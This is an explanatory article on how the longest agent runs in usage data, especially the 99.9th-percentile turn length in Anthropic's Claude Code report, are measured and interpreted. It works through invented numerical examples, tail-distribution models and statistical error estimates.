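# What the longest agent runs in usage data reveal about AI autonomy

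## What counts as an agent's run, and what an extreme percentile measures

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools in a loop to pursue a goal set by a person. A coding agent asked to fix a bug, for example, searches the project's files, edits some of them, runs the tests, reads the errors and tries again, without anyone typing in between. Companies that sell agents and outside analysts with access to usage records publish figures on how long the agents work before they stop, and the longest runs draw the most attention.

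The best-known figures concern Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the median stretch of work lasts about 45 seconds and barely changed in the months around the turn of the year. Over the same period, the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one stretch in a thousand exceeds, rose to more than 45 minutes, about sixty times the median. It is therefore accurate to say either that the agent works for under a minute and little is changing, or that it works for most of an hour and the figure is rising quickly. Choosing between these descriptions requires knowing what the measured time includes and what causes an extreme percentile to change.

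### One request, from prompt to answer

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to fix the date filter on an invoice page, which leaves out the last day of the month. The program passes her message to the model, which responds with a tool call, a single action such as reading a file or running a command. In this case, it is a search for the filter's code. The program runs the search, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. The model opens a file, changes a line and runs the test suite. One test fails, so the model changes a second line and runs the suite again. All the tests pass, and the model writes a short summary with no tool call, which ends the loop and returns control to the developer.

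Everything from her message to that summary is one turn. If she then asks for a new test, a second turn begins, and both turns and the pause between them belong to one session. Liu, Qiu and colleagues use the same division in *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, a study of one week of traffic from GitHub Copilot's coding agent. Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) call the turn a "request" in *TraceLab*. They logged 43 developers' everyday use of Claude Code and of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and found that a request took a mean of 10.8 tool calls but a median of only two.

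Session length is a poor measure of agent work because people leave sessions open. In Zhu and colleagues' data, the mean session lasted 8.2 hours, and 92% of session time was spent waiting for the human. Capping each idle gap at one hour reduces the mean to 1.8 hours, of which the model and its tools were working for about 40 minutes.

### Where the clock starts, pauses and stops

Turns have the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose that during the invoice fix, the model generates text for a total of 90 seconds, the quick tools take 10 seconds, and the test suite runs twice, taking four minutes each time. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. The developer approves most of them immediately, but one prompt appears while she is making coffee and goes unanswered for six minutes.

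| What the clock counts | Length of the turn |
|---|---|
| Everything from message to summary (wall-clock time) | 15 min 40 s |
| Only the model and its tools at work (active time) | 9 min 40 s |
| Only the model generating | 1 min 30 s |

Real records contain all these quantities. Anthropic's *Monitoring* documents the usage records, or telemetry, that Claude Code can automatically send to a customer's monitoring system. The telemetry measures a turn's duration in wall-clock time. A tool call's duration includes the wait for permission, which is also timed separately. Another counter measures active time, excluding idle periods. An analyst can use any of these measures and truthfully label the result "how long the agent ran".

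A question to the user is harder to classify than a permission prompt. In Anthropic's report on autonomy, a turn ends when Claude finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. In the logs behind *TraceLab*, the tool Claude Code uses to ask the user a question appears as another tool call, which can take minutes. Suppose the agent asks whose time zone the filter should follow, and the developer replies after 20 minutes. By Anthropic's definition, the job becomes two shorter turns. If the question counts as a tool call, the job is a single turn of 35 minutes and 40 seconds, including the wait.

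Almost any rule for measuring a run's length includes the time spent running slow commands. In the data of Zhu and colleagues, tools accounted for about 60% of request time. Most tool calls finished almost immediately, but the 4% that ran for more than a minute made up 85% of all tool time. A team with a slow test suite will therefore record longer turns than a team with a fast one, even if both use the same model on the same bug.

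Closing a laptop can also inflate a turn's measured length. According to the public documentation of *TraceLab*, a dataset released by the University of Washington group SyFI, a turn's length is the time from the user's message to the agent's last output. If a developer closes the laptop while tests are running and opens it the next morning, the turn's length includes the night. If she closes it after the agent's summary has arrived, the night adds only to the session's length.

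Even the starting point can be unclear, since software writes some of the messages that look like a user's. *TraceDance* (2026), which examined recorded sessions, found that people had written 74.8% of the inputs to Claude Code and only 30.8% of those to OpenClaw, another agent. The rest were reminders, skill instructions and scheduled "heartbeats" that wake the agent. A log that opens a new turn at each of these splits one long stretch of unattended work into several short ones. In the experiments of *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026), by contrast, Codex logged exactly one completed turn per session, however much work the session held, and the study dropped turns as a basis for comparing agents. Turns from two companies' logs are comparable only if both logs would have divided the invoice fix in the same places.

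### A thousand turns in order of length

If you sort 1,000 turns from shortest to longest, the median is about the length of the 500th. The 99.9th percentile is the length of the 999th, because only one turn is longer. Analysts call the longest turns, usually the top 1% or 0.1%, the tail. The figures below are invented, but the median and the 99.9th percentile are roughly those of Claude Code.

| Place in line | Earlier month | Later month |
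|---|---|---|
| 500th (median) | 45 s | 45 s |
| 900th | 4 min | 4 min |
| 990th | 12 min | 12 min |
| 999th (99.9th percentile) | 25 min | 45 min |
| 1,000th | 70 min | 70 min |

If one turn in a sample of 1,000 lengthens from 25 to 45 minutes, the 99.9th percentile can rise by 80% while the median stays the same and the mean rises by only 1.2 seconds. In a sample of a million, lengthening at most 1,000 turns is enough to produce the same rise in the 99.9th percentile, even if the other 999,000 don't change. A larger sample makes the 99.9th percentile less sensitive to chance, but the figure still describes only one turn in a thousand.

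The median can also change while the 99.9th percentile stays the same. For example, the median would halve if every turn now under two minutes took half as long. The percentile doesn't depend on how long the turns beyond it last. The 1,000th turn in the table could last 70 minutes or three days without changing the 999th.

Real distributions are at least this lopsided. In Liu and colleagues' Copilot data, the median turn took 63 seconds, but a minority of very long turns pulled the mean up to 396 seconds, slightly above the 90th percentile of 392.

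How rare a long turn is depends heavily on whose turns are counted. Among the 43 developers studied by Zhu and colleagues, the 99th percentile of request time was 43.9 minutes, close to the 99.9th percentile for Claude Code as a whole. Turns of about that length were therefore roughly ten times as common in this small group, who build computer systems for a living, as across a mass-market product. The tenfold gap is only rough because the two sources measure time differently, as the time-zone question showed, and the developers' logs run several months later and include Codex. It does show that long turns could become more common if more people like these developers entered the data, even if nobody changed how they work.

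### What run time gets mistaken for

People read several things into a long run, and each of them can come apart from the clock.

The length of a run doesn't measure the difficulty of the task. The standard measure of difficulty comes from METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do. Its time horizon is how long people take to do the tasks that a model completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that this is not how long agents can act autonomously. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a job that takes an expert two hours might take an agent half an hour. A long run can also consist of many shorter tasks. METR gives the example of solving 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems in a row, which it counts as a one-hour task done 1,000 times.

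A long run can also contain little work by the model. *AI Agent Autonomy*, by Jellyfish Research, an analytics firm that studies software teams, examined a small sample of extremely long runs. One had lasted over three hours because the agent was waiting for an automated build-and-test process to finish. In another, the agent was checking on something every ten minutes and producing no output. A short run can contain a lot of work if the agent starts subagents, further agents that each do part of its work. Ten subagents working in parallel for six minutes do an hour of work in a six-minute turn.

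Autonomy most nearly means working without supervision, and a run's duration is a weak guide to how closely it was supervised. When Anthropic had Claude score individual tool calls from its public API for autonomy on a scale of 1 to 10, system-health checks run at regular intervals averaged 8.0, among the highest scores of any group. Such a check can finish in seconds with no person involved. An hour-long turn in which a developer approves forty edits one at a time lasts much longer but is much more closely supervised.

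A long run also isn't necessarily a successful one. Liu and colleagues sorted Copilot turns by type, and in one type, 9% of the total, tool calls kept failing and the agent kept retrying. The median turn of this type took 36 model calls, against nine or fewer for every other type. The failures clearly made these turns long. Some presumably still ended in working code, but the telemetry can't confirm this because it records whether each command succeeded and contains no source code. Users notice such problems too. In Anthropic's sample of interruptions, 17% came because Claude was "slow, hanging, or excessive".

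### Autonomy as a feature of a deployment

Run time is only a proxy for autonomy, a word Anthropic uses loosely to mean the degree to which an agent operates independently of human direction and oversight. Anthropic treats autonomy as a characteristic of a deployment, which includes the model, the user and the product. In the invoice fix, the developer approves every edit under the default settings. With auto-approve, which lets the agent act without asking permission for each step, the same model makes the same edits while she is at lunch. The model's abilities are identical in both cases. Its behaviour still affects its autonomy, since a model that stops to ask about time zones is handing a decision back to her.

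Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, take a similar view. They note that roboticists have usually tied autonomy to time, calling a machine autonomous if it can run for long stretches with nobody at the controls. Their own definition leaves out duration and describes autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. They divide autonomy into five levels based on the role left to the user.

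| Level | User's role | Who does what |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user directs the work and the agent helps on demand |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and carry out tasks |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for expertise and preferences |
| 4 | Approver | The agent turns to the user only for sign-off in specified risky situations |
| 5 | Observer | The user can only monitor |

Feng and colleagues don't define any of their autonomy levels by a number of minutes. In their account, an agent that can only call a calculator is highly autonomous if it runs continuously in the background without supervision, while a very capable agent that must consult its user before each action has little autonomy. They leave the choice of level to the developer. Usage data suggest that the user has a larger role, because users can turn auto-approve on or off at any time.

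### Four candidate explanations for a moving tail

The 99.9th percentile of turn length could rise because models have improved. A more capable model can keep working where an older one would have got stuck or stopped. If that were the only cause, the percentile should jump when a new model comes out, for the same people doing the same kind of work. But a better model could also lower the percentile by finishing the old tasks sooner.

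A change in who uses the product could also make the tail grow. If a product gains people who habitually hand over big jobs, or loses people who only ask quick questions, the tail grows even if no individual user's behavior changes. Statisticians call this a composition effect. Following a fixed set of users over time would show it.

The same people may also bring different tasks. A developer who spends December on a hobby project and January on small fixes to her employer's billing system will log turns of different lengths in the two months, even if the model and her habits stay the same. To rule this out, an analyst has to compare similar tasks.

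Tooling is everything the product adds around the model, including permission settings, subagents, background commands, and the speed at which the model's text arrives. A change to any of these can suddenly lengthen or shorten recorded turns. For example, Anthropic released a fast mode for its Opus 4.6 model that generates output 2.5 times as quickly. Tooling changes should appear as breaks in the data at particular software versions, but they are hard to distinguish from the effects of a new model when a company releases both in the same week.

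The four also affect one another. A strong new model attracts new users, leads existing ones to try larger projects and gives the company a reason to loosen the permission settings. Anthropic says that it cannot measure such changes separately in its own turn-length data, and that the published figure is their net result.

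## Anthropic's Claude Code report: the longest turns nearly double

Anthropic published its turn-length figures on 18 February 2026, in a study of millions of interactions with Claude Code and with its public API, which other companies use to build products on its models. The turn lengths come only from Claude Code, Anthropic's own product, where it can follow a job from start to finish. It can't do that for the agents its customers build.

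### What the chart shows

Anthropic's chart shows the 99.9th percentile of turn duration, as a seven-day rolling average, for all interactive Claude Code sessions, in which a person and the agent go back and forth. It rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It fell slightly after mid-January, and elsewhere in the study Anthropic puts it at about 42 minutes, presumably the latest reading.

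The median turn length fluctuated between 40 and 55 seconds, and nearly every percentile below the 99th stayed roughly the same. Anthropic thinks this is to be expected in a fast-growing product, because new users are inexperienced and less inclined to give the agent much autonomy. Its summary of the findings refers to the "longest-running sessions", but the figures are for individual turns.

The restriction to interactive use matters because it may leave out long automated runs. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a later Anthropic study with a similar restriction, excludes "headless" runs, in which a user or a script launches Claude Code with a single prompt, and use through software development kits. Much of this excluded work runs inside automated pipelines, and Anthropic calls it a substantial share of activity. If the February study made the same exclusions,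 its chart omits runs started by a script, even those that last all night.

The near-doubling of the 99.9th percentile also means that long turns became more common, but how much more depends on how quickly turns become rarer as they get longer. If, among the longest turns, doubling the length makes a turn four times as rare, then turns of more than 45 minutes roughly tripled in frequency, from about one in 3,200 to one in 1,000, though they remain very rare. The same assumption puts the 99.9th percentile at 3.2 times the 99th, close to the ratio of 3.5 that Jellyfish Research found in its customers' Claude Code records.

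All these numbers may include time Claude Code spends waiting for someone to approve a command, because Anthropic's definition doesn't list a permission prompt among the events that end a turn. Even rare waits could matter at this percentile. If one turn in a thousand contains a prompt left unanswered during a long lunch break, those turns alone could make the figure as long as the break. Experienced users turn on auto-approve more often, which removes these waits, so growing trust could reduce idle time in the longest turns while adding real work to them.

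### Would a better model make the line jump?

The longest turns grew steadily longer across model releases. Anthropic's main inference is that model capability wasn't the only cause, since otherwise turn length should have jumped at each launch. It suggests that heavy users also came to trust the tool and applied it to more ambitious work, and that the product improved. Anthropic also takes the smooth rise as a sign of a "deployment overhang", meaning that existing models could handle more autonomy than they exercise.

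Anthropic says only that capability isn't the whole explanation, but its argument still depends on an assumption about how quickly a new model would affect the data. The release dates show why that assumption is needed.

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 29 September 2025, the smaller Haiku 4.5 in mid-October and Opus 4.5 in late November. *Claude Opus 4.5 Hits 80.9% SWE-bench, 30-Min Autonomy* (Cross, 2026) also dates Opus 4.5 to November. The next major model, Opus 4.6, came out in early February. The line's low point therefore almost coincides with the release of Sonnet 4.5. There is little or no published data from before that release to compare the rise with, so readers can't tell whether the longest turns were already getting longer in the summer or only began to when Sonnet 4.5 came out. Only the release of Opus 4.5 allows a clean test of how a major model affected a rise already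 under way.

Suppose a company releases a more capable model, which raises the 99.9th percentile from 25 minutes to 45, while the users, their tasks and the product stay the same. What would the chart look like?

If everyone switches overnight, the daily figure jumps by 20 minutes and the rolling average takes a week to rise by the same amount. If people switch gradually, each day's turns are a mixture of the two models. Under the rule that doubling the length makes a turn four times as rare, the 99.9th percentile of the mixture is √((1 − *s*) × 25² + *s* × 45²) minutes, where *s* is the new model's share of turns. With half the turns on each model, it is about 36 minutes. The table shows both cases, with the gradual switch spread evenly over eight weeks.

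| Days since release | Overnight switch: 7-day average | Gradual switch: share of turns on the new model | Gradual switch: 7-day average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 min | 0% | 25 min |
| 3 | 34 min | 5% | 25 min |
| 7 | 45 min | 13% | 27 min |
| 14 | 45 min | 25% | 30 min |
| 28 | 45 min | 50% | 35 min |
| 42 | 45 min | 75% | 40 min |
| 56 | 45 min | 100% | 44 min |

In the gradual case, the line never gains much more than three minutes in a week, and nobody could pick out the release date from the chart, even though the new model is the only cause of the rise. The rise looks gradual mainly because adoption is slow. The rolling average only spreads an overnight jump across seven days, which would still look like a step on a chart that covers about five months.

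The smooth trend is evidence against a pure capability explanation only if users moved to new models quickly. They may have, since the heavy users who produce most of the long turns are probably also the people who try a new model in its first week. In that case, if capability alone explained the trend, Opus 4.5 should have caused a visible jump in late November. But Anthropic's post doesn't give the share of turns that ran on each model, so we can't tell how quickly users switched.

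Even fast adoption wouldn't quite settle whether a gradual rise comes from better models. Jellyfish Research, which separated long turns by model, reports that the increase after a new release "isn't immediate", and attributes the delay to people needing time to discover how much they can ask of the model. If that is right, a sudden gain in capability can produce a gradual rise even when everyone switches on the first day. Anthropic would presumably attribute this rise to users building trust, but it is just as much an effect of the new model, because users would have had nothing to discover without it.

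### The decline after mid-January

The fall in the length of the longest turns is better evidence for Anthropic's conclusion than the smoothness of the rise. Anthropic released no major model between late November and early February, yet the longest turns got a few minutes shorter in that time. Unless the existing models got worse, something other than capability caused the drop. This shows only that other causes can account for a change of a few minutes, though, and the rise was about 20 minutes.

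Anthropic offers two hypotheses about the decline. The user base doubled between January and mid-February, and a larger, more varied population could have changed the distribution. People may also have gone from open-ended hobby projects back to narrower work tasks when the holidays ended. Anthropic thinks the explanation is most likely a combination of these and other factors it hasn't identified.

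Growth in the number of users could easily explain the fall. In the extreme case, newcomers account for half of all turns and none of their turns is long. The longest 1 in 1,000 turns overall would then be the longest 1 in 500 among established users, and under the same tail rule the percentile would drop from 45 minutes to 32. Newcomers' short turns would need to make up only about 13% of the total for it to fall to 42 minutes. If anything, it is surprising that the percentile fell so little. Perhaps newcomers used the product lightly, some of them ran long jobs from the start, or established users' turns were still getting longer.

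Anthropic could test both hypotheses against its records. If growth is the cause, accounts opened before January should show no decline, and the number of 45-minute turns per day shouldn't fall, since newcomers only add short turns. If the return to work is the cause, those same accounts should have produced fewer long turns in late January than in late December. Most people were back at work on Monday 5 January, and by the 11th a trailing seven-day average would contain no holiday days. A return to work should therefore produce a drop over roughly a week and then a plateau, while growth should produce a decline that continues as long as newcomers keep arriving. Anthropic's wording, that the figure "has declined somewhat since mid-January", fits a continuing decline slightly better, but it is too vague to rely on.

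Both hypotheses also have implications for the earlier rise, which Anthropic doesn't discuss. Claude Code was growing quickly in the autumn too. If newcomers reduce the length of the longest turns, they were doing so then, and established users' longest turns grew by more than the headline figure suggests. But the line peaked in early January, just as the holiday break ended. If hobby projects lengthened turns over Christmas, part of the climb to 45 minutes was seasonal, and comparing late September with early January overstates the lasting change. A single line for all users doesn't show which effect is larger.

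Two accounts of the chart disagree about its most recent movement. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, a news article on the study, describes a steady rise followed by a slight decline from mid-January. Latent Space's *Anthropic's Agent Autonomy study*, in a newsletter for AI engineers, describes a dip as the user base doubled and then a rebound with the release of Opus 4.6. A rebound at a launch would weaken Anthropic's argument, which relies on the absence of such movements. However, Opus 4.6 had been out for only about two weeks when the study appeared, so a seven-day average could provide very little evidence about its effect.

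### Why the top 0.1%?

On Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, commenters on Anthropic's study criticized its choice of percentile. dmbche called it cherry-picking, saying that the study used three months of data from an unrepresentative pool of users, focused on the longest 0.1% of turns, and had not shown that turn time is a proxy for autonomy. Another commenter, louiereederson, saw no clear trend in the appendix's charts of lower percentiles, found the trend at the top more suspect as a result, and suspected data mining. Because the user base was changing so fast, louiereederson argued, Anthropic should show the percentiles separately for groups of users who joined at different times.

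The climb of 20 minutes over three months can't be explained by chance, even though some percentile will move by chance if you look at enough of them. Under the tail rule used above, and assuming turns are independent, chance would typically shift a 25-minute percentile by less than half a minute in a week with a million turns. Turns aren't fully independent, because one enthusiastic user can produce dozens of long ones, but it would take extraordinary clustering to produce a climb this large.

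Looking at the tail is also reasonable. A commenter, bpodgursky, who sometimes gives Claude tasks of 30 to 45 minutes, replied that most requests are quick questions or tiny fixes. Their length depends on the task, and a better model has no reason to spend longer on them. The median is therefore a poor measure of whether people are handing over bigger jobs, because it would almost always stay flat if people also kept asking small questions. Anthropic also discloses the flat median, immediately before it reports the rise.

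The cohort objection is much harder to answer. Anthropic had the data to test it, since the same study breaks down auto-approve and interruption rates by how many sessions a user has had, for accounts opened after 19 September 2025. But the post contains no such breakdown for turn length, its headline measure. Plotting accounts opened before October separately from all others would have shown whether the longest turns grew because people changed their habits or because different people joined.

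Anthropic's own staff are the closest thing to a fixed group of users. Between August and December, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This suggests real change within a fairly stable population. But Claude judged both the difficulty and the success of those sessions, employees of an AI company aren't typical users, and the study gives no turn lengths for them. Several models were also released during the period, so the internal figures, like the public ones, can't separate the effects of capability and trust.

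In the same thread, the commenter Havoc objected that minutes are a meaningless unit unless one controls for how fast the model produces text. A Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobbyist computer, might take over six hours on a task that a specialised service finishes in 20 seconds. Another user, dcre, replied that Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 generate text at similar speeds, and that a smarter model may need less text to reach the same result. If dcre is right about the speeds, they can't explain the rise within Claude Code, but Havoc's objection still applies to comparisons between companies.

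Anthropic concedes much of this in the study. It calls turn duration "an imperfect proxy for autonomy", since better models and subagents can shorten turns while harder tasks lengthen them. Turn duration could therefore stay flat while people delegate much more work, or it might rise because they give the agent harder problems, even if they watch it just as closely as before. Anthropic's lead finding, that Claude Code "is working autonomously for longer", goes further than these caveats allow. It isn't true of the typical turn, and for the longest turns the word "autonomously" is justified only if turn duration measures autonomy.

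### What the API sample can and can't add

To look beyond its own product, Anthropic drew a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its public API. The calls come from thousands of customers and many kinds of agent, from coding tools to programs that send meeting reminders. Anthropic couldn't measure how long these agents ran, because each request reaches the API separately and it has no reliable way to tell which requests belong to the same agent's job. It can see that an agent ran a command, and the context sent with that request, but not the rest of the job. An agent that worked for a whole weekend would appear in the sample as a few unconnected actions.

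Sampling by tool call also gives more weight to agents that make many calls. Software engineering accounts for nearly 50% of the sampled calls, but its share of jobs or of deployed agents could be much lower. For example, if a typical coding job takes 20 calls and every other kind of job takes four, coding would produce half the calls even if it made up only one job in six. The turn-length data count every turn once, however many tool calls it contains, so the API sample and the Claude Code percentiles can't be combined into one picture of how much agents do.

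The study's reassuring numbers are weighted the same way, as shares of actions. About 73% of the sampled calls appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as an email to a customer. Claude classified the calls, and when Anthropic checked by hand, it found that Claude had sometimes labeled calls as having human involvement when they had none, so the true share is probably lower. The classifications can also miss human involvement, since a customer's staff may review an agent's output where Anthropic can't see it. Some of the riskiest-looking actions were probably security tests.

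Claude does the classifying because Anthropic doesn't let its researchers browse customers' data. In what Anthropic calls privacy-preserving analysis, Claude reads and labels the interactions, software groups similar ones into clusters, and the researchers see only totals and averages. The system drops any cluster with too few distinct customers or tool calls. This protects people whose work would be recognisable, but it also means that a job only two or three companies give to Claude won't appear in the results, however long it runs or however much damage it could do.

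Aggregation seriously limits what the study can show about extreme turns. An unusual three-hour turn in Claude Code counts towards the 99.9th percentile like any other, but aggregation tends to remove the details of what the agent was doing. The study doesn't break its longest turns down by task, so readers can't check whether many of them were slow test suites or forgotten permission prompts.

### Later figures from Anthropic

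Anthropic said in February that it planned to extend the analysis over time. Its June study covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from roughly 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026, a period that includes all but the first days of the original chart. The study counts the actions Claude takes after each prompt instead of continuing the original series in minutes. Slow tests and unanswered permission prompts can't inflate that count.

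The average was around 10 actions per prompt, and the distribution was as lopsided as the one for time. About 2% of sessions averaged more than 100 actions per prompt, one in 270 averaged more than 200, and one in 2,300 more than 500. Sessions averaging more than 200 were therefore about five times as rare as those averaging more than 100, which is close to the fourfold drop per doubling assumed above for turn lengths. These are averages over whole sessions, so single turns must sometimes go well beyond them. Very long chains of work therefore exist, but because Anthropic pooled the seven months for these figures, we can't tell from them whether such chains became more common as the 99.9th percentile rose.

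The June study does show that the work changed. Sessions devoted to fixing broken code fell from 33% of all sessions in October to 19% in April. Operating software, which includes deploying it and running data pipelines, rose from 14% to 21%, and writing and data analysis together rose from about 10% to 20%. A shift of that size could change the length of turns even if the model stayed the same. The study also shows that Anthropic can sort sessions by type and month, and comparing December with January for each type of work would help test the holiday hypothesis.

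The published turn-length series appears to stop in February 2026. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies track how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee agents' actions, and how companies divide their computing power, but it doesn't propose tracking turn length.

Outside researchers may be able to ask Anthropic for a table of turn lengths by sign-up month and model. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside groups designed their own studies of Anthropic's usage data. Anthropic collected the data with its privacy-preserving tool, and the groups analysed the aggregate results independently. Anthropic has since invited other researchers to express interest. The table would suit this arrangement well because it needs only aggregates over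 large numbers of users, so nobody would have to read transcripts.

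## How a changing mix of turns can move the 99.9th percentile

The 99.9th percentile can rise because people hand over long jobs more often, or because the jobs they hand over take longer. An invented example shows how hard it is to tell which has happened. Its numbers reproduce a rise from 25 to 45 minutes, like the one in Claude Code, but they don't describe any real product.

Suppose a coding agent handles two kinds of turn. Nearly all are ordinary turns, such as quick questions and small fixes. Their median length is 45 seconds, one in a hundred lasts more than five minutes, and practically none reaches 20. The other turns are delegated jobs, in which a user leaves the agent to do something big on its own, like build a whole new feature. Delegated jobs make up a share *w* of all turns, and their lengths follow an exponential distribution with a mean of *m* minutes. A job's chance of ending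 in the next minute is therefore the same however long it has already run, and a fraction e^(−*t*/*m*) of the jobs last longer than *t* minutes.

Beyond 20 minutes, every turn is a delegated job, so the share of all turns that last longer than *t* is *w* × e^(−*t*/*m*). Setting this share to one in a thousand and solving for *t* gives the percentile:

99.9th percentile = *m* × ln(*w* / 0.001)

The formula works only if delegated jobs are common enough to fill the top 0.1% of turns. At the start, they make up 0.23% of turns and last 30 minutes on average, which puts the 99.9th percentile at 30 × ln 2.3, or 25 minutes. The percentile rises to 45 minutes if their share roughly doubles to 0.45% with no change in mean length, or if their mean length grows to 54 minutes with no change in share.

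| Invented example | Start | More delegated jobs | Longer delegated jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of turns delegated (*w*) | 0.23% | 0.45% | 0.23% |
| Mean length of a delegated job (*m*) | 30 min | 30 min | 54 min |
| Median turn | 45 s | 45 s | 45 s |
| 99th percentile | 5.2 min | 5.5 min | 5.2 min |
| 99.9th percentile | 25 min | 45 min | 45 min |
| 99.99th percentile | 94 min | 114 min | 169 min |

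Someone who sees only the median, 99th and 99.9th percentiles can't tell the last two columns apart. The columns differ at the 99.99th percentile, the length that one turn in 10,000 exceeds. Making delegated jobs more common adds about 20 minutes to every percentile among the longest turns, while making them longer multiplies each of those percentiles by 1.8, which adds far more minutes at the extreme. If a company published the 99.99th percentile alongside the 99.9th, outsiders could test whether delegated jobs had become more common or longer.

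The 99.99th percentile still wouldn't show whether existing users are delegating more or heavy delegators are joining, which would be a composition effect. The middle column looks the same in both cases.

### Dilution by newcomers

In the month when delegated jobs are 0.45% of turns, the percentile is 45 minutes. If newcomers who never delegate then double the total number of turns, while established users carry on as before, delegated jobs fall to 0.225% of turns and the percentile drops to about 24 minutes. The chart would show the whole rise reversed, even though the agent completes as many 45-minute jobs per day as before.

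The real decline in Anthropic's figure, to about 42 minutes, was much smaller. Assuming Claude Code's turns doubled along with its user base and established users didn't change, the invented model matches this decline only if newcomers delegated 0.36% of their turns. That is about four-fifths of the established users' rate, which seems high for beginners.

Dilution can also hide part of a rise. Suppose the percentile rises from 25 to 45 minutes while newcomers, who never delegate, cause the total number of turns to double. For delegated jobs to reach 0.45% of all turns, established users must delegate 0.90% of theirs, nearly four times the share at the start. For their turns alone, the percentile would rise from 25 to 66 minutes.

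### When very long turns are less rare

These results assume that turn lengths follow an exponential distribution, under which very long turns quickly become rare. Lengths might instead follow a power law, in which each doubling of length makes a turn rarer by the same factor. The share of turns longer than *t* is then proportional to *w* × *t*^(−α), and a smaller α means more turns are extremely long. The rule used earlier for Claude Code, that doubling the length makes a turn four times as rare, corresponds to α = 2.

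Under a power law, doubling the share of delegated jobs multiplies the 99.9th percentile by 2^(1/α), whereas in the exponential example it adds 21 minutes. The effects can differ considerably:

| Shape of the tail | Delegated share doubles, starting from 25 min | Newcomers double the turns, starting from 45 min |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, mean 30 min | 46 min | 24 min |
| Power law, α = 2 | 35 min | 32 min |
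| Power law, α = 1.2 | 45 min | 25 min |

The test based on the 99.99th percentile also fails if the lengths of delegated jobs follow a power law. With α = 2, making delegated jobs 3.24 times as common has exactly the same effect on the longest turns as making each job 1.8 times as long. Either change moves the 99.9th percentile from 25 to 45 minutes and the 99.99th from 79 to 142. The two changes differ only among the shorter delegated jobs, which are mixed in with ordinary turns. To tell the changes apart, an analyst would have to know which turns were delegated as well as how long they lasted.

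We can't tell from the published percentiles which tail shape is right. In the Claude Code records of Jellyfish Research, the 99th percentile is 27 minutes and the 99.9th is 94 minutes. An exponential tail with a mean of 29 minutes fits both numbers, and so does a power law with α of about 1.85. The two differ at the 99.99th percentile, which would be 2.7 hours for the exponential and almost 5.5 hours for the power law. In the logs of Zhu and colleagues, the 90th and 99th percentiles of 6.4 and 43.9 minutes imply an α of about 1.2, but a six-minute turn may be too ordinary to be much of a guide to the longest ones.

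With a record of every turn, an analyst can estimate α directly. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-Law Distributions in Empirical Data*, recommend a method that starts from a cutoff beyond which the power law seems to hold. For each turn above the cutoff, the analyst divides its length by the cutoff and takes the logarithm. The estimate of α is one divided by the average of these logarithms, so an average of 0.5 gives α = 2. (Clauset and colleagues use α for a number that is larger by one, because they describe the density of the distribution instead of the share beyond a given length.)

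Choosing the cutoff is hard because ordinary turns distort the estimate if it is too low, and few turns remain if it is too high. Clauset and colleagues chose the cutoff that made the fitted curve most closely match the data beyond it, and found that this works well with about 1,000 observations beyond the cutoff. If the power law starts at the 99th percentile, getting that many observations requires a total of about 100,000 turns.

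Even then, the data may not follow a power law. Clauset and colleagues show that small samples from exponential and lognormal distributions can also look roughly straight on logarithmic axes, so the common check of looking for a straight line can mislead. They recommend testing whether a power law is plausible, then comparing its fit with those of the alternatives. They also warn against estimating α by fitting a line to a histogram on logarithmic axes. On artificial data with a true α of 1.5, as defined here, that method gave values between about 0.2 and 0.5.

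### How far chance can move the figure

Even if the users, their tasks and the agent do not change, the 99.9th percentile will vary from month to month because a different set of turns happens to be long. Deng, Knoblich and Lu (2018), in *Applying the Delta Method in Metric Analytics*, give the standard formula for the typical size of this variation. If the turns are independent, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) divided by the density of turns at the percentile, where *n* is the number of turns, *p* is the share that fall below the percentile (here 0.999), and density measures how closely packed turn lengths are at that point. When turns are sparser there, changing a few of them moves the percentile further.

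In the invented example, the density at the 99.9th percentile is 0.001/*m*, and the formula reduces to roughly *m*/√*k*, where *k* is the number of turns beyond the percentile. With a mean job length of 30 minutes, the error is as follows:

| Turns in the sample | Turns beyond the 99.9th percentile | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 9.5 min |
| 100,000 | 100 | 3 min |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.9 min |

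The difference between two months has a larger error than either month alone. With 10,000 turns in each month, that error is about 13 minutes, so a rise from 25 to 45 minutes could easily be chance. With a million in each, the error is only 1.3 minutes, and chance is not a plausible explanation. A million turns are also enough for the 99.99th percentile to show whether there were more jobs or longer ones, because the two explanations predict values 55 minutes apart and each value has an error of three to five minutes. Ten thousand turns are too few for this, because the 99.99th percentile then depends on the single longest turn.

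The density is hard to estimate where there are few turns, and a small mistake in it can badly distort the error. Deng and colleagues avoid the problem by taking the ends of the interval from positions in the sorted list of turns. Among 10,000 independent turns, a 95% confidence interval for the 99.9th percentile runs from about the 16th-longest turn to the 4th-longest. When the true percentile in the invented example is 45 minutes, those turns last roughly 31 and 73 minutes. The interval extends about twice as far above 45 minutes as below it, which a single "plus or minus" figure would not show.

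These errors are all underestimates if a few users supply most of the long turns. Suppose each user with any turns above the 99.9th percentile has 16 of them. The thousand such turns in a sample of a million then contain only about as much information as 63 independent ones, and the error grows from about one minute to nearly four.

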